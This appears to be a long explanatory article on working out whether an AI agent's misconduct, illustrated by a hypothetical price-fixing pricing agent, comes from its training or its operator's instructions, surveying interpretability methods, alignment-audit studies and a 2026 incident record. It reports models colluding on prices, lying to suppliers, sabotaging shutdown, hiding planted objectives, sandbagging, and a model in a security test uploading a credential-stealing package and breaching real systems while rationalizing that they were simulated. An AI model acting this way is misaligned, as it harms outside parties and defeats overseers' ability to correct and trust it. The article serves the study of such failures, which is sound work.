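Activation patching uses two runs. For the pricing agent, it would work as follows:

1. Run the model with the margin instruction and save its activations.
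2. Run it again with a neutral instruction of the same length, so that the tokens line up.
3. Repeat the second run, but replace the activation at one layer and token with the saved one.
4. Measure how much of the difference in behaviour returns.

If the probability of an offer is 0.60 in the first run, 0.02 in the second and 0.31 after patching, the patch has restored half of the difference, because $(0.31 - 0.02)/(0.60 - 0.02) = 0.5$. Repeating the patch at other layers and tokens shows where information about the instruction can affect the offer.

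Steering tests whether a direction is enough to produce a behaviour, while ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on it. The two tests can give different results. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched four open-weight models for features that make a model give malicious answers. In two of the models, steering against the feature that was best at producing such answers didn't reliably suppress them. Ablation is usually closer to what an investigator wants to know, which is whether the agent would have made the offer without that direction.

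### What to compare an intervention with

Adding a large enough vector to a model's activations will change what the model writes, whatever the vector's direction. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), a random vector had no obvious effect on GPT-2-XL when it was as large as a normal steering vector, but had a noticeable effect at ten times that size. Investigators should therefore compare the effect of the candidate direction with the effects of many random directions.

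In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) examined how much a comparison with random directions can prove. They steered Qwen3-14B with a direction meant to stop it from agreeing with users who are wrong, and then with 320 random directions. No random direction matched the full effect, but on average they produced 26.5% of it. Directions that only loosely resembled the original, with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 (where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular), produced 73%. So a direction can easily beat random ones without being the specific direction the model uses. These figures come from one behaviour at one layer of one model.

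Luo and colleagues also argue that directions of equal length aren't equally strong, because a model's output is more sensitive to some directions than to others. They adjusted the strength of each direction until it had the same effect on unrelated prompts, measured by

$$\kappa = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p'(\cdot \mid x)\big)\big]$$

where $p$ and $p'$ are the model's next-token probabilities before and after steering, and KL is a standard measure of how far apart they are.

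Ablation needs a different adjustment because it removes different amounts along different directions. In a model with 8,192 numbers per activation, an activation of length 100 typically extends only about 1 unit along a random direction, but might extend 20 units along the candidate. Ablating the random direction would then change almost nothing, and the candidate would look special only because ablating it removed more. A fairer test also subtracts 20 units along the random direction.

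Unrelated features are a tougher comparison than random directions because the model represents them. Vetter and colleagues steered features with suspicious labels and 50 features drawn at random from the same pool. All of these features had become more active after training on harmful advice. In the three models where they ran this comparison, steering the suspicious features produced malicious answers 2.2 to 4.6% of the time on average, while steering the random ones did so at most 0.2% of the time. But only about a fifth of the suspicious features in the whole study worked.

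Finally, investigators should compare ablation's effect on the misconduct with its effect on the model's general abilities. If the price offers stop because the agent can no longer write a coherent email, the result is not evidence of motive. Investigators should check that the agent still sets sensible prices and answers suppliers. They should also check the lawful behaviour closest to the misconduct. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff* (2026) gives the example of making a model more willing to answer harmless questions that sound dangerous, while checking that it still refuses the dangerous ones.

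On new questions, the direction Luo and colleagues found made two models better at correcting users who were wrong, on both scores they used. But in three of the four combinations of model and score, it also made the model worse when the user was right, which looks more like general contrariness than concern for facts. Similarly, ablating the pricing agent's direction might stop the agent from writing to rivals at all, even about a product recall.

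### Varying the instruction and the metric

Suppose that the ablation passes these comparisons and the offers nearly stop. This shows that the agent uses the representation, but the retailer's instruction could still be what put it there. To separate the two, investigators can repeat the ablation under three conditions:

- **Present:** the original "maximize margin" instruction and the margin score.
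- **Reversed:** an instruction to sell as cheaply as possible without making a loss, with a score that rises as prices fall.
- **Absent:** an instruction to keep the price list up to date, with no score.

Investigators should choose the direction beforehand, using separate runs, and start each test before the first message to a rival, with the agent's notes cleared. In each condition, they should record how strongly the direction is active while the agent decides what to do, then count violations with and without the direction ablated. The violations should include something other than price offers, such as lying to suppliers to get lower costs, which the retailer's policy could forbid in all three conditions.

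The numbers below are invented. Each count is out of 100 runs, and the count after ablating the margin direction is in brackets.

| Pattern | Condition | Margin reading | Price-floor offers | Lies to suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned goal of profit | Present | 0.8 | 62 (9) | 31 (6) |
| | Reversed | 0.7 | 49 (8) | 27 (5) |
| | Absent | 0.7 | 53 (7) | 28 (6) |
| Operator's metric | Present | 0.8 | 60 (12) | 5 (4) |
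| | Reversed | 0.1 | 1 (1) | 4 (4) |
| | Absent | 0.1 | 2 (2) | 3 (3) |
| Hybrid | Present | 0.8 | 60 (12) | 33 (9) |
| | Reversed | 0.1 | 1 (1) | 44 (43) |
| | Absent | 0.1 | 2 (2) | 3 (3) |

Under the original instruction, all three patterns have about the same margin reading and number of price offers, and ablation reduces those offers about equally. The lies to suppliers distinguish the operator's metric from the other two patterns, but an investigator who tested only the original instruction couldn't tell a learned goal from the hybrid.

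If the representation and its influence persist without the instruction and the score, the result favours a learned goal as the explanation, whereas if they disappear, it favours the operator's metric. A count near 50 in 100 runs has a standard error of about 5, so a difference between 49 and 53 is within sampling error.

In the hybrid pattern, the price offers also disappear, but under the reversed instruction the agent lies to suppliers in 44 runs. Ablating the margin direction barely affects the lying, because the agent is no longer pursuing margin. The investigators should then look for a second direction that tracks whatever target the agent is assigned. If ablating that direction reduces the offers in the first condition and the lies in the second, they have evidence that training made the agent ready to pursue any target past its limits. They would also need to check whether other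 models lie just as often under the same conditions.

Both changed conditions have possible confounds. A model may infer that a retailer wants profit even if nobody mentions it, so offers in the absent condition could still come from the context. The reversed condition avoids this problem, but its prompt includes prices and losses, which may keep the margin reading high even if the agent isn't pursuing margin. An ablation that doesn't stop the offers is also ambiguous, since another pathway may produce them without the one investigators removed.

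### Which company's training put it there

If a disposition persists when the instructions change, that suggests it is in the weights, but both companies may have changed the weights. Comparing the model before and after each stage of training can narrow down which company's changes produced the disposition.

The best-known example concerns emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in unrelated areas. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues studied this at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on thousands of examples of wrong advice. A version trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

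To find the cause of the misbehaviour, the researchers gave the original and fine-tuned models the same 44 prompts and compared the activity of 2.1 million sparse autoencoder features. They took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and steered the original model with each one. After further tests, they kept the ten that controlled the misbehaviour most strongly. The strongest of these was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they called it a "toxic persona" feature. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. Both times, they limited the steering strength so that at most 10% of answers were incoherent.

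This is good evidence that training changed how the model used a representation and that the representation affected its behaviour. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was relatively easy, because they already knew about the misbehaviour, could reproduce it easily and had fine-tuned the model only briefly. Training on thousands of simulated businesses would change far more in the model, making the relevant feature harder to identify.

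Vetter and colleagues improved on the before-and-after comparison by fine-tuning a second copy on good advice in the same field. Subtracting that copy's feature activity removes changes that come only from training on the field's text, such as medical text. If the retailer fine-tuned the model on its own margin scores, investigators could make a similar comparison by training another copy on the same sales records without rewarding margin. The feature that changed most isn't necessarily the cause, because Vetter and colleagues found no relationship between the size of a feature's change and its effect when steered.

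The comparison also shows that a representation and the disposition to act on it can have different origins. The persona features existed before fine-tuning, which only made them more active. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work in which researchers found directions for personas early in pretraining and could still use them to steer the finished model. So the retailer's model may have learned what a price-fixing manager is like from the developer's training text, even if the retailer's fine-tuning led it to act like one.

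It is therefore more useful to find out which version of the model first makes the offers without being told to pursue margin. If the developer's release makes them in 3 of 100 runs and the retailer's fine-tuned version in 50, that points to the retailer's training. If both make them in about 50, the disposition was already there when the retailer received the model, and earlier checkpoints could show which stage of the developer's training produced it.

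Several results complicate this inference:

- Fine-tuning may remove a restraint instead of adding an aim. In the study by Vetter and colleagues, training on harmful advice also weakened features connected with refusals and with the model's identity as an assistant. Strengthening one of these in a fine-tuned Llama model cut malicious answers from 22.9% to 1.7%.
- Harmless training can amplify an existing fault. Wang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o without safety training sometimes recommended suicide to users, and that fine-tuning it on benign human-written data made this worse. If something similar happened at the retailer, both companies' training would have contributed.
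- The direction that controls a behaviour may not be what training wrote into the weights. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* discusses an experiment in which removing one direction from a model's activations cut misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction from the change that fine-tuning had made to the weights cut them only to 13%.

Tracing a disposition to particular training text is harder still. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features, and found many about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably make models malicious, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from them produced malicious behavior at rates of up to about 10%. The documents came from a public collection that may differ from the models' real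 training data. The result shows what kind of text activates the features, but not that such text created them.

### What behavioural tests can settle without internals

The persona-feature studies read and altered activations. For some apparent learned goals, researchers changed the prompt, read what the model wrote, and found that the behavior had a simpler explanation.

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) examined reports that models resist shutdown. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a series of maths problems and warned it partway through that asking for the next one would shut down its machine. The model went ahead immediately in only 7% of 1,000 runs. In most of the others, it tried something else first, such as submitting its answers early.

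The model had also been told to finish the problems, which could explain its behaviour without a survival drive. When the researchers told it in advance to allow a shutdown, compliance rose to 84%. When they said this instruction took priority over everything else, compliance reached 100%, even if they added that the model would be wiped and replaced. It also complied every time if the shutdown came after the task was finished. The researchers concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the behaviour, although they didn't rule out a weak preference for self-preservation.

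One commenter objected that the model may still have treated shutdown as an obstacle to its task but given more weight to the explicit instruction. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's results can't rule this out. That possibility would matter for a hybrid explanation, because a retailer's prompt can't anticipate every limit an agent might break while pursuing a target.

Models can also disobey a clear instruction. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026) reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Some sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of trials despite an explicit instruction not to interfere with it. Models were also less likely to obey that instruction when it was in the system prompt, where an operator would normally put it, than when it was in the user's message. Investigators should therefore test several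 wordings in both places before concluding that the retailer's prompt caused the conduct.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven office-style computing tasks. In one, the model had to fix a budget shortfall and could take credits from another team without the finance department's approval. The researchers changed one feature of the situation at a time, including whether the shortcut was allowed, whether it was useful and whether the official route worked.

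The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs. Blocking the official route raised the number of shortcuts from 4 to 37 out of 210 runs, while telling the models that success was critical made no difference. In a separate audit, AI models read the transcripts of the 86 cases and judged 83 to be shortcuts towards the assigned task, but people haven't validated these judgements. The reported percentages imply that about 18 of the 86 cases weren't violations, because they came from the two of the eight conditions that allowed the shortcut.

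These results favour explanations based on the assigned task over an independent aim such as acquiring resources for their own sake. But they don't rule out training as a cause. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 took no shortcuts under the same conditions. When the official route was blocked in the budget task, one model took the credits and GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall. This resembles the hybrid pattern, in which the goal comes from the situation and training affects what the model will do to reach it. The study measured only behaviour, so it can't show what representation, if any, the models that took shortcuts share.

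### From a tendency to a past event

Even a very successful intervention shows only what the model tends to do in re-runs. Suppose ablation cuts the offers from 62 to 9 in 100 runs. If it causes no new offers, it prevents 53 of the 62. But investigators can't tell from these numbers whether the offer the agent actually sent to a rival last spring was like one of those 53 or one of the 9 it would have sent anyway.

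Investigators can test the original incident more directly by using its transcript. They can recompute the activations just before the first offer and check that the direction was unusually active there, since an intervention may work through a pathway that was inactive at the time. They can then ablate the direction at those tokens only, leave the rest of the text unchanged, and compare the probability the model assigns to the recorded offer with and without ablation. This way, they don't have to guess how the rival would have replied. They should do the same for paraphrases of the offer and for a routine message, in case ablation has only made the original wording less likely.

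If the offer becomes much less probable and the routine message doesn't, the investigators can report that the representation was active when the agent wrote the offer and made the offer more likely. They still can't rule out that another cause would have been enough without it. Because the recorded context contained the margin instruction, they also can't tell from this replay whether the representation came from training or from the retailer's prompt.

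## How often audits are right, and what a positive finding is worth

After these tests, the retailer's investigators might report that the model has a learned goal of profit. How much weight to give the report depends on how often their methods find a goal that is there (the hit rate) and how often they find one that isn't (the false-alarm rate). Because nobody knows for certain what goals ordinary models have, researchers measure these rates by planting a goal or habit in a model, having auditors investigate it without knowing what was planted, and checking their answers. Researchers call a systematic search for undesired objectives an alignment audit.

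### One hidden objective and four teams

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the hidden objective of doing whatever reward models supposedly score highly, even where users wouldn't want it. Reward models are networks that developers train to imitate human judgements and then use to score another model's answers during training.

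The researchers first trained the model on documents describing 52 invented biases of reward models, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate, even when it is unsuitable, and penalizing advice to see a doctor. They then used example answers and rewards to train the model to exploit 47 of the biases. They also trained it not to reveal this objective under hostile questioning.

This training could have produced 47 separate habits instead of one objective. To check, Marks and colleagues tested the five biases that appeared only in the documents, and the model exploited those too. When a news article in the prompt described a new bias, such as a preference for code blocks, the model sometimes acted on it even while answering an unrelated question. It did so less often when the article attributed the preference to another group, such as mathematicians. This is good evidence of a general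 disposition, and the retailer's investigators would need similar evidence of a disposition to pursue profit.

Four teams then audited the model without knowing how it had acquired its behaviour. To succeed, they had to trace an odd habit (ending poems with a verse about the poem itself) to the reward-model biases and list more than 90% of them.

| Team | Access | Route to the answer | Total hours worked |
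|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, sparse autoencoders | A feature active on a sentence about concerning behaviour | 1.5 |
| 2 | The same | Odd replies in conversation, then related features | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no sparse autoencoders | Revealing replies, then keyword searches of the data | 10 |
| 4 | Queries to the model only | None found | More than 70 |

The three successful teams all found the planted documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the pretraining texts they received. Team 3 wrote the start of the model's reply itself, a technique called prefilling. The text it wrote ended "I should remember not to mention", and some of the model's continuations mentioned reward models. Team 4 noticed suspicious behaviour but couldn't rule out that the developer had trained each odd habit directly. The training data, which contained no examples of some of the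 habits, would have helped it rule this out.

Team 1's time makes sparse autoencoders look more effective than they were. Marks and colleagues had planned a single team with these tools, but one member in New York solved the game in 1.5 hours, before most of the team in California had woken up. The researchers then made that member a separate team, so Team 1's time is that of the fastest individual, picked out afterwards.

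The researchers later found that a simple search by meaning could also have found a planted document. Given the sentence Team 1 had used, a small separate language model ranked one of the planted documents 20th among the training texts. This search never used the audited model, so Team 1's feature may have been responding to text about AI misbehaviour rather than to anything hidden in the model.

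When the researchers used examples of the behaviour itself, such as a recipe with unwanted chocolate, the search usually missed the documents, but the relevant sparse autoencoder features were active. Marks and colleagues concluded that interpretability can help an audit in principle, but that they would need more blind experiments to know whether it does in practice.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B. Two prompting techniques had revealed information in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples from the original model, but they revealed almost nothing in the new one. The researchers did find a feature that was active when the model exploited several different biases, in a sparse autoencoder trained on neither the documents nor the altered model. However, the feature was also active on chemistry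 and other technical text, and the researchers knew what they were looking for. They didn't run an auditing game, so it is unclear whether a blind auditor would have noticed the feature.

### AuditBench

Auditing one model can't establish a general hit rate. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B by planting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. The behaviours included flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and passing off hard-coded answers to programming tests as real solutions. The researchers taught each model its behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the model to conceal it.

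An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always talk to the model it was auditing, and usually had one other tool. At the end of each audit it made ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any was right. This is a lenient standard, since attributing the price agreement to a cause would require investigators to settle on an explanation rather than list ten.

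| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without generated prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools drew the model away from its usual replies, where it had learned to conceal the behaviour. But these tools helped only when a second model wrote a wide range of prompts and ran them all. When the agent had to write its own prompts, it never used plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it.

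One planted behaviour was to give Anthropic researchers only praise. When the tool had the model with this behaviour write messages as a user, the model claimed to work at Anthropic. The agent then checked how the model treated users who made that claim, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another.

How a model was trained affected success about as much as the choice of tool. Success across the tools averaged 51.3% for models that learned from documents and had weaker concealment training, but 22.2% for models that learned from conversations and had stronger concealment training. Tools that read or altered activations raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easier group, but lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points on models with the stronger concealment training.

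Accurate evidence often didn't lead the auditing agent to the right answer. For a model that hard-coded answers to programming tests, the sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems. The agent asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour. In another case, a summary correctly described a model growing more enthusiastic during a conversation, but the agent mistook this for sycophancy. Some tools also created false leads. Models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them. A more capable agent might make fewer of these mistakes.

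### Comparing models

*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) uses AuditBench's models to test two ways of comparing a fine-tuned model with its original. The first subtracts the original weights from the fine-tuned ones and keeps only the dominant direction of change. It improved substantially on earlier methods for models trained on documents, but stayed near the baseline for those trained on conversations. The second exaggerates the differences between the two models' next-token probabilities, which brings out words the fine-tuned model would otherwise rarely write. It performed as well as the first without access to the weights.

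Comparing two models' outputs may be enough to find how they differ. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that a language model describing differences in two models' behavior did about as well as a method based on sparse autoencoders.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, compare how easily models learn. They fine-tune a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour while allowing only a small, random share of the trainable parameters to change. A model that already has the behaviour should pick it up more readily. Their measure is

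$$R = \frac{e_p}{e_1}$$

where $e_p$ is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after training a share $p$ of the parameters, and $e_1$ is the result after training all of them.

The researchers planted five behaviours that appeared only when the system prompt suggested that nobody would review the model's answers. Ten prompting attacks couldn't distinguish these models from matched controls, but training 5% of the parameters distinguished all five from their controls. The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted, which is that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't. With 5% of the parameters trained, $R$ was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs.

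Investigators could try this on the retailer's model and a comparison model, using examples of agents offering price floors. If the retailer's model learned faster, that would suggest an existing tendency but wouldn't reveal the aim behind it. The comparison model would have to be equally good at pricing, because skill alone might speed up learning. Kane and colleagues haven't compared their method with simpler ones in a realistic audit.

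### Inferring an objective from behaviour

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, a paper published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, try to recover the objective itself. They assume that a model's objective gives each answer $o$ a score

$$R_\theta(o) = \theta \cdot \phi(o)$$

where $\phi(o)$ is a list of numbers describing the answer and $\theta$ is the weight given to each number. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from a model before training towards the objective and one from after. The probability that the objective favours the later answer $o^+$ over the earlier one $o^-$ is

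$$P(o^+ \succ o^-) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha\,[R_\theta(o^+) - R_\theta(o^-)]}}$$

where $\alpha$ controls how sharply the probability responds to a difference in score.

Many values of $\theta$ can explain the same answers, so the objective cannot be identified from a limited set of pairs. Bou and colleagues therefore compute a probability distribution over $\theta$ and update it with each new batch of pairs. A wide distribution means many objectives still fit the data.

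They tested this on small models that they had trained to avoid toxic language. The distribution of inferred objectives narrowed over five rounds. To check the result, they retrained the original model with the average inferred objective, and toxicity fell about as much as it had with the true objective. When they trained with the objective from the first round alone, one model avoided toxic words by writing fragments such as "Edit. And". An objective that explains the behaviour seen so far can therefore be a very poor basis for predicting what a model would do in pursuit of it.

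A narrow distribution can still miss the right answer because it covers only objectives that the scoring formula can express. More data will usually narrow it even if none of those objectives is correct. More transcripts would not separate "raise margin" from "do what the operator says" if they all contained the margin instruction. The experiments also used single answers of about 20 tokens, which are far shorter than months of negotiation.

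### Whether the rates carry over to real cases

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues raise this concern about their own models, citing Minder, Dumas and colleagues. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that simple interpretability techniques could reveal what some document-trained models had been fine-tuned on, and that such training changes a small, interpretable set of representations. AuditBench's results fit this explanation, because reading activations helped mainly with document-trained models. A goal that a model learned over thousands of simulated businesses might leave more diffuse traces. Marks and colleagues add that a real objective may never be written down in the training data, where the teams could find the one they planted.

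Planting can also make an audit harder, because the researchers trained their models to conceal what they had planted. The retailer's model may have had no such training. The published hit rates could therefore be too high or too low for a real case. The rates for tools that read activations seem more likely to be too high, since those tools' advantage largely disappeared on AuditBench's harder models.

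There is much less evidence about false alarms. In the audits by Marks and colleagues and in AuditBench's main results, every model had something to find. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) makes this point about the original auditing game, in which auditors were asked what was wrong with the model, not whether anything was. An auditor who suspected every model would have done no worse in these audits.

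Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, included clean models as well as models that sandbagged, meaning they concealed abilities during a test. One team produced five models, two of which performed below their ability unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were clean, but the team had given them harmless oddities, such as overusing double negatives. After up to 160 person-hours without training the models, the auditors had caught one sandbagger, missed the other and wrongly flagged all three clean models. When they could also train the models, they still classified only two of the five correctly.

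The team that made these models was trying to fool the auditors, and the game was too small to give a general rate. In an easier practice game, the auditors missed one sandbagging model but flagged no clean models. So the false-alarm rate depends heavily on which clean models the auditors examine.

Egler and colleagues measured how detection trades off against false alarms. Their AI auditor gave a risk score to eight models with harmful fine-tuning and five with benign fine-tuning, 20 times each. With all the tools available, it detected 56.2% of the harmful cases at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 60.1% at 5%. Allowing no false alarms cut detection to 6.2%. These figures are imprecise because the false-alarm rates come from only 100 audits of the same five benign models, so 1% is a single audit. The 56.2% was also the best result at that false-alarm rate among nine combinations of tools.

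### The arithmetic of a positive finding

The hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate is a likelihood ratio. It measures how much more probable a positive finding is if the model has the goal than if it doesn't. Bayes' rule uses it to update the odds:

$$\text{odds after the finding} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{\text{hit rate}}{\text{false-alarm rate}}$$

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the model has a learned goal of profit in 100 of 1,000 cases like the retailer's, so the prior probability is 10%. An audit with a hit rate of 75%, which is generous by AuditBench's standards, would flag 75 of those 100. If its false-alarm rate is 15%, it would also flag 135 of the other 900. A positive finding would then be right in 75 of 210 cases, or about 36%.

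| Evidence | Flagged, with the goal (of 100) | Flagged, without it (of 900) | Probability of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tool, 15% false alarms | 75 | 135 | 36% |
| One tool, 5% false alarms | 75 | 45 | 63% |
| Two tools with independent errors, 15% false alarms each | 56 | 20 | 74% |
| Two tools with mostly shared errors, 15% false alarms each | 71 | 122 | 37% |

The prior matters just as much. If re-runs under neutral instructions had already raised the probability of a learned goal to 50%, a positive finding from the first tool would raise it to 83%. Investigators couldn't then count the same re-runs again as part of the audit. A negative finding would lower the probability from 10% to about 3%.

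The last two rows show why agreement between tools can add very little evidence. If their errors are independent, the second tool wrongly confirms only 15% of the first tool's 135 false alarms. In the last row, it confirms 90% of them, along with 95% of the correct findings. Given the first result, the second tool's likelihood ratio is therefore $0.95/0.90$, or about 1.06, which raises the probability that the finding is correct only from 36% to 37%.

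Different tools may make the same mistakes. In Taylor and colleagues' game, the harmless oddities made clean models look suspicious in transcripts and also set off the deception probes. For the retailer's model, a probe and a sparse autoencoder might both respond to the subject of price-fixing, whether or not the agent was pursuing it. Kane and colleagues argue that their method adds confidence because it works differently from others. That is plausible, but to check it, investigators would have to run the tools on the same clean models and count how often they wrongly flag the same one.

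The choice of clean models for measuring false alarms is critical for attribution. The retailer's agents are already known to have agreed on prices, so the relevant rate is how often an audit reports a learned goal in a model that colluded only because of its instructions and metrics. None of these studies measured that rate, and a low rate on well-behaved chatbots would not substitute for it.

The retailer's investigators could estimate the auditors' false-alarm rate themselves. They would take models that offer price floors only while under a margin instruction, mix them with models that have a planted goal of profit, and give them all to auditors who don't know which are which. If the auditors raised no false alarms on 20 instruction-driven models, the true rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Showing that it was below 5% would take 59 such models with no false alarms.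 Auditing a few models repeatedly can't replace testing more models, because the auditors may make the same mistake about the same model every time.

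## What investigators found in the incidents of 2026

Researchers in these experiments could check an auditor's answer because they had planted the behaviour themselves, but investigators of a real incident have no known answer to check against. Several had to attribute misconduct anyway in 2026. The most thorough attempt is Anthropic's September assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into outside companies' systems during security tests. The misconduct was hacking, but like the retailer's investigators, Anthropic had to determine whether the fault lay in the model or in the way people had set it up.

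In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 received a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's machines and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to its prompt, it had no internet access, but an error in the test environment, which an outside partner had built, left it connected. The prompt also didn't specify which systems the model could attack.

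The model read that a simulated employee would regularly install a Python package whose name nobody had registered. It decided to register the name on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, and upload a package that would steal credentials. It took more than a thousand actions to get an account. Fifteen outside machines then installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's live database.

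### Why Anthropic withdrew its first account

In July, Anthropic explained that its prompt had described the environment as a simulation, so the model had treated real systems as part of the exercise. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic blamed operations and the harness (the software around a model) more than the model's alignment. The equivalent for the retailer would be a finding that the prompt was at fault.

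This account relied on the model's chain of thought. An early response on the forum LessWrong, *Claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, called for better thinking about what a model believes when its reasoning is motivated. One of Anthropic's monitors had the same weakness. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the chain of thought, but about 50% when it saw only the actions and their results.

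Anthropic withdrew the claim in September, after further tests cast doubt on the model's statements. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest. It now thinks the model interpreted evidence in whatever way allowed it to continue.

### Evidence from questions and re-runs

To find out whether Mythos 5 could recognize the real internet, Anthropic showed each tool output from the transcript in isolation to separate instances of the model. These instances classified 79% of the outputs as signs of a real system. During the incident, the model's reasoning clearly described the outputs as real in only three cases, about 1%. It treated 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation and did not address whether the other 27% were real.

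The gap between 79% and 1% probably overstates the bias. The separate instances answered a direct question, while the original model had to raise it unprompted. The separate instances also hadn't seen the earlier context, including the false assurance that there was no internet access. Anyone who trusted that assurance would discount some signs of a real network.

Still, the assurance seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. An internal research model in another of the incidents received the same assurance, and its reasoning described 31% of the evidence as real, while separate instances judging the same evidence out of context called 66% of it real. The comparison covers only a period when that model was debating the question, which partly explains why its 31% is so much higher than Mythos 5's figure.

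Mythos 5's answers to questions also varied with factors unrelated to whether the internet was real. Shortly after it committed to the upload, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in about 88% of answers. By action 250 this fell to about 15%, although the model was still receiving signs of a real network. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers when told its reply was a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, in 56% of cases it switched to saying it was certain that everything was simulated, and in 7% it stopped or limited its actions.

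The most useful experiment for attribution changed the evidence the model saw and recorded both what it wrote and what it did. Anthropic restarted the transcript at action 67, when the model was about to commit to the upload, and added signs that the network was real, such as realistic certificate information. The model then wrote that its target might be real in 88% of re-runs, up from about 11%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it) stayed at about 45%.

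A much more explicit edit did change the model's actions. When a tool output stated that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of re-runs it looked for a simulated way to do so. Milder evidence changed what the model wrote but did not make it more cautious, as it should have if a simple mistaken belief had caused the conduct. The model carried on unless the evidence was beyond dispute, which is closer to recklessness than to an honest mistake.

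The model's tendency to continue what it was already doing explains part of its conduct. Anthropic restarted the model near its harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of re-runs when the reminder was the last thing in its context, but in only 40% when three of its own turns followed the reminder. Without a reminder, it never stopped. But this tendency doesn't explain why the model chose the upload at action 67, before it had published anything.

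In single-turn replays from the same point, Mythos 5 declined to proceed about 23% of the time, most of the other models declined 53 to 67% of the time, and Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 always declined. Every model received the same text, so the operator's prompt can't explain the difference. But the other models were continuing work they hadn't done themselves, which may have made it easier for them to stop.

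Language models graded most of these outputs. Anthropic therefore has more confidence in differences between conditions than in any single percentage.

### What the activations added

Anthropic also looked for signs that the model's activations didn't match its words. The table includes a similar reading from the internal research model. A rationalization signal counted as stable if it covered at least 10 tokens of an answer in at least three of five NLA runs.

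| Reading | Result | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Template lens: words of uncertainty where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated | 11.6% of token positions | 8.2% in a matched control |
| NLA: signals that the environment was real, at actions where Mythos 5 called it simulated | 44 of 234 actions (19%) | None reported |
| NLA: stable rationalization signals where Mythos 5 answered that its actions were harmless | 103 of 2,430 answers (4%) | None reported |
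| NLA: the same signals where the research model said it wouldn't attack a real target, then carried on | 10 of 210 answers (5%) | No reliable signal in answers where it accepted that the target was real and stopped |

Only the template-lens figure has a matched control. For the 44 actions, Anthropic checked that the surrounding text contained no use of the word "real" and no doubts about the simulation, so the NLA wasn't just repeating nearby words. But the NLA's descriptions are ambiguous. One referred to a real Stripe checkout page loading, which could mean that the page worked properly rather than that it was outside the simulation.

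Anthropic itself gives an innocent explanation for the rationalization signals, too. In these answers, the model was arguing that its environment was simulated, and it would probably have continued its attack afterwards. An NLA description such as "building a justification for continuing" may therefore describe only the argument it was writing.

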